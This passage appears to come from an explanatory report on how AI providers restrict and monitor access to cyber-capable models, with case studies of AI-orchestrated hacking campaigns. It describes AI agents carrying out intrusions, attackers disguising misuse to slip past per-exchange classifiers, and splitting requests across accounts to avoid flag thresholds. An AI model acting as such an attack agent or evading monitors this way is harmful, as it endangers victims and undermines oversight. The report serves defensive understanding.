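Hardware keys are worth having for trusted access because a stolen login is one of the most direct ways to take over an approved person's account, even though none of the three cases began with a stolen password. They can't stop an owner who wants to share an account, but having to hand over a physical device makes sharing less convenient.

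Spending limits protect customers from large bills much better than they protect other people from attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for breaking into AISI's hardest simulated network was $168, so a thief could attempt a serious attack under a limit that most companies would consider low. A limit would hinder resellers more, because their business depends on heavy use of each stolen key.

A key that expires after an hour would be a greater obstacle to the same attack, because the median run took 15.4 hours and the thief would have to steal a new key many times. But a program needs some way to get its next key, often a longer-lived credential, and a thief who finds that credential can get new keys too. The customer therefore has to protect it more carefully than the short-lived keys.

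Promptly closing the accounts of people who leave would not have changed the outcome for Mythos Preview, but it takes little effort and removes accounts that nobody has a reason to watch. A company should also replace any shared API key that the person could have copied, because the key still works after their login is closed. When a contractor changes projects without leaving, the company has to review their permissions separately.

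These controls all protect an honest owner against a thief, so the false accounts are the hardest case for them. When the owner is the one misusing the account, the provider has to refuse the application or recognise the network from how its accounts behave.

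## What can a provider detect after granting access?

A provider can detect much of the misuse on its own service, especially if it keeps enough data to compare requests over days and across accounts. It can't see how people use models they download and run on their own machines. Many business customers don't want the provider to keep a record of their work, so AI companies have had to find ways to monitor accounts without having employees read the contents.

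### From one exchange to a closed account

Detection starts with a classifier that checks each exchange as it happens. If the classifier flags an exchange, the provider can block the answer or, as Anthropic often does, hand the conversation to a weaker model. A handover disrupts honest users less than a block, so the provider can make the classifier stricter.

A classifier that sees one exchange at a time can miss an attack made up of many harmless-looking requests. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against about 50 organisations that Anthropic documented in September 2026. In that operation, an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

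The next stage is therefore to review an account's activity over time. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated systems that search a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. An account's history is most useful for detecting stolen keys, because the only sign of theft may be that an account that has summarised contracts for months suddenly starts scanning networks.

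Providers also look for links between accounts, such as shared network addresses, which is how Anthropic traced the networks of false accounts used to copy Claude. A person then investigates the most serious cases and can look at the customer's business and ask for an explanation.

If the investigator finds misuse, the provider can suspend the account. Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw the access it gives vetted security workers.

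### How often the alarms are wrong

AI companies publish few error rates for their cyber classifiers. Anthropic reports that Fable 5's classifiers leave more than 95% of sessions alone, but this figure doesn't separate correct blocks from mistaken ones or show how many attacks got through.

Anthropic has given fuller figures for Constitutional Classifiers, a related system that mainly blocks help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In a 2025 test on an older Claude model, the system cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that an improved version refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Cyber classifiers probably make more mistakes, because honest security work looks much more like an attack than ordinary chemistry looks like weapons work.

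A weak classifier can be useful if the provider keeps a record of its flags on each account. Suppose a service has 100,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to attackers, and each account makes 200 requests. The classifier flags 2% of the attackers' requests and 0.1% of everyone else's, and the flags are independent.

| When the provider investigates | Attackers found, out of 100 | Honest users investigated, out of 99,900 |
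|---|---|---|
| After an account's first flag | 98 | About 18,100 |
| After its third flag | 76 | About 110 |

Waiting for a third flag before investigating an account misses 22 more attackers, but it cuts investigations from more than 18,000 to fewer than 200. About two in five of the investigated accounts would belong to attackers, compared with about one in 190 if the provider didn't wait.

This method depends on knowing which requests come from the same user. If an attacker spread the same 200 requests evenly over 20 accounts, the chance of any account reaching a third flag would be about 2%, so the provider would have to link the accounts before counting flags. Real flags also aren't independent, since someone who analyses malware for a living may set off dozens in a day. The provider therefore needs to know what work a customer normally does.

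### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code. Its November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, attributed the activity with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broken into a few of them.

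Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. The attackers disguised the misuse as legitimate work, and the safeguards on individual exchanges did not stop them. Their pace was harder to hide, because at the peak Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, and that pattern shows up in an account's history even when each request looks harmless.

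Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It did not say when the misuse began, so outsiders can't tell how long the group had been active before anyone noticed. Detection came too late to prevent breaches at the organisations the group had already entered. But Anthropic could see the whole campaign, which no victim could do from its own systems alone.

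The evidence came from Anthropic's own records, which were detailed enough to show that Claude sometimes invented credentials or presented public information as a secret discovery. But the report did not include technical traces, such as the attackers' network addresses, that would have let other defenders check the attribution or search their own systems for the same group.

### The attacks on South Korean financial firms

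In late September 2026, someone began using AI agents to break into South Korean banks. The attacks came to light on 30 September (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). By 6 October, they had reportedly affected at least seven institutions and 68,000 people.

The main tool was ARTEX, a program that looks for weaknesses in networks and plans how to exploit them. A Chinese security engineer had published it earlier in the year for learning and research. ARTEX has no built-in model, so users connect it to another company's.

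*How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026) reports that Korean investigators found traces of ARTEX in the attacks. The US security company CrowdStrike then published its findings in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) on 7 October, a week after the attacks became public. The public accounts don't credit any AI provider with noticing the campaign.

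CrowdStrike's evidence was unusually good because the attacker had left files open on the internet. Coker (2026) explains in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* that the researchers traced the attacks to one network address, which hosted ARTEX and a document of instructions for Claude Code. The document led them to a second address with records of Claude Code sessions, ARTEX settings and notes the agent had saved.

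The records show that the attacker mainly used ARTEX with a DeepSeek model. They also used GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and xAI's Grok 4.6 in some Claude Code sessions. Claude Code can run with other companies' models, and the prompts then go to whoever hosts the model. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) says it isn't clear which model ran the other sessions. It also quotes CrowdStrike's view that the attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller, so DeepSeek may have seen only the reseller's account.

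It is therefore unclear how much Anthropic could have detected. CrowdStrike says the attacker asked Claude where criminals usually sell stolen Korean data, a question a provider should be able to recognise as suspicious. But if another model answered, Anthropic may never have received the question. Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), a republished Reuters report, says Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment.

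The attacker's identity is also uncertain. CrowdStrike has moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. One session contained personal details for a CV, including an age of 26, but *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the user had first entered a birth date that would make them 19. Police had found 28 network addresses connected to the attacks, most of them used to hide the attacker's real location.

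The number of known victims kept rising after CrowdStrike's report. On 14 October, the financial regulator counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). Two weeks later, the public total was at least 20 firms (Jun, 2026, *Bithumb, Mirae Asset, Daishin join growing list of cyberattack victims*). Nobody has shown that the same person attacked all of them. Regulators also detected more than 4.4 million scans of financial systems on 21 October, mostly from North Korean addresses, but warned that an address doesn't prove who is behind an attack.

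Victims needed time to work out what the attackers had taken. The brokerage Daishin noticed and blocked suspicious access on 17 October, but did not announce the theft of data on 38,490 customers until 28 October. It first had to review more than 60,000 signals disguised as legitimate requests. KB Kookmin Bank initially reported 119 affected people and later raised the figure to 2,210.

In *Papers at the Front Door*, a newsletter essay critical of identity checks, Avis (2026) argues that an identity register would not have helped find this attacker because the exposed files were enough. She is probably right about this case, especially if the attacker bought access from a reseller. But investigators can't count on the next attacker leaving files exposed. A provider would also have session records like the ones this attacker exposed, if it had kept them and connected them to an attack.

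### Why customers object to monitoring

Most customers in regulated industries wanted zero data retention, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. With zero retention, the classifier can still block a request, but nobody can examine it later or compare it with others.

The arrangement has exceptions. For example, Anthropic keeps files that customers upload through its file service until they delete them, and it doesn't normally extend the arrangement to products still in beta.

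On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, even for organisations with zero data retention. *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* applies the rule on every platform that offers these models. Consumers saw no change because the company already kept their data. Anthropic argued that it could detect the most sophisticated misuse only by comparing activity across sessions and accounts. It also said that some recent misuse had involved credentials stolen from business customers, so monitoring would protect those customers too.

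Many customers accepted the safety argument but still couldn't use the models. Their main objections, and Anthropic's replies, were:

- **Law and regulation.** CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms saw a conflict with privacy rules, including the EU's data protection law. That law doesn't forbid all storage, but a company needs a legal basis for it and must limit how long it lasts. Anthropic's first rule did set a limit, with automatic deletion after 30 days.
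- **Outsiders reading confidential work.** Some firms handle legally privileged papers or drug-safety reports that only certain people may see. According to The Context's *Mythos Has a Hidden Price* (2026), Anthropic allowed staff to read a conversation only if it was flagged for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing. A small group of reviewers did this with tools that blocked copying and logged every access. This reduces the risk of a leak, but an outsider still sees the document.
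- **Another company holding the data.** A firm may have to notify its own customers and change its contracts before a new supplier can store their information. Tighter controls at Anthropic don't remove that work.
- **Training.** Customers might fear that a provider would train models on stored data. Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission and never will.

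These replies dealt with misuse of the stored data better than with the storage itself. Anthropic then changed where it would store the data.

### Storage that the customer controls

Anthropic developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers and released it as a public beta in November 2026. The customer keeps prompts and answers in its own cloud storage, protected by its own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems can analyse the data there, but staff at Anthropic and the cloud company cannot read it. The Stack reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy a month before Anthropic announced its own. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* calls OpenAI's system Private Safety Processing.

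When Anthropic's system finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. The case contains no prompts or answers, so the customer can forward it to its ordinary security-alert software without spreading confidential text. The team can then look up the original conversation in the customer's own storage.

| | 30-day retention | Zero data retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
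|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps prompts and answers | The provider | Nobody, after the automatic check | The customer |
| What automated systems can compare | Activity across time and accounts | Nothing beyond a single request | Activity across many requests |
| Who can read a flagged conversation | A few approved Anthropic reviewers, and the customer if it keeps its own copy | Only the customer, if it keeps its own copy | The customer's staff |
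| Main weakness | Regulated firms may be unable to use the model | Misses attacks spread over many requests | Depends on the customer to investigate |

The new system works best when the customer is honest. If a thief uses a bank's key, or the bank's own agent breaks into an internal database, the bank has good reason to act on the alert and knows its systems better than Anthropic does. But customers need staff to read the alerts, and a small firm may not have anyone available at night.

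The system is weaker against a customer who intends harm, because the alert goes to the organisation that is misusing the model. The provider can still screen individual requests and decide which organisations qualify, but it loses the independent human review that might confirm a suspicion. Linking accounts may also become harder when each customer holds its own data. Anthropic doesn't train its classifiers on this data, so it can't use real mistakes found there to improve them directly.

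Until the new system was ready, Anthropic gave eligible organisations full zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. For those customers, it gave up the monitoring across requests that it had called necessary in June. It presumably judged that established, regulated companies were unlikely to be the source of an attack, although attackers could still steal their keys.

Most vetted security workers still have to accept data retention, which is reasonable because their requests face fewer safeguards. Anthropic is also reducing the number of stolen keys that monitoring has to catch. From 15 December 2026, even the lowest tier of its Cyber Verification Program will no longer accept long-lived keys.

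### Customers behind other companies

A provider also sees less when people use its model through another company. With Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, the cloud company runs Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and the data stays in that company's environment. This suits customers who already trust the cloud company. But if an attacker has accounts with both Anthropic and a cloud company, evidence of the attacker's activity is split between the two, and someone has to combine it.

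Products built on a model create a similar problem, because thousands of users may share the product company's account. The provider may not know who they are and can't easily tell one person's long attack from many people's unrelated questions. Suspending the account to stop an attacker also cuts off every honest user of the product.

Anthropic limits this risk for its vetted cyber models. A company may build a defensive product on them with Anthropic's approval. It must leave data retention on, and its customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts. Members who use the models through one of Google's platforms must also turn on data sharing with Anthropic.

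These rules work only with companies that cooperate. An illegal reseller has no reason to identify its customers, and it may use several providers at once. The South Korean attacker used models from at least three companies, so even a provider that watched its own service closely might have seen only a small part of the campaign.

### Models that no provider can watch

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't see the prompts or withdraw the model. A person who rents computers to run it leaves some trace with the cloud company, but that company may see only that the machines are busy.

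Taking down a tool doesn't remove existing copies either. The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026) reports that ARTEX's developer stopped releasing public versions after the attacks, but anyone who had already downloaded it could presumably keep using it. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a second campaign in which a group CrowdStrike tracks used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model against several high-value targets.

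The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models overall. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. The estimates use different tests, so the difference between them is approximate.

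If open models stay as far behind closed ones in cyber skill as they are now, account controls can keep a new level of hacking skill away from most attackers for about half a year. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which solved AISI's hardest simulated network, in September 2026. An open model with similar skill might appear around March or April 2027, which would end the defenders' head start.

Once an open model matches an older closed model's cyber skills, controls on the closed model no longer keep those skills from a determined attacker. The controls still make casual misuse less convenient, and monitoring can still detect a stolen key or an agent that goes beyond its task. By then the provider also has a newer model to protect, so the controls remain useful as long as closed models stay ahead of open ones.

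How much half a year helps depends on the target. A well-defended system may be vulnerable only to the newest models, so restricting them protects it. Many organisations are much easier to attack. South Korea's regulator found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial firms it reviewed, and the attacker there had mainly used a fast, lightweight DeepSeek model. Closer monitoring of the most capable closed models would probably have made little difference for firms like these.
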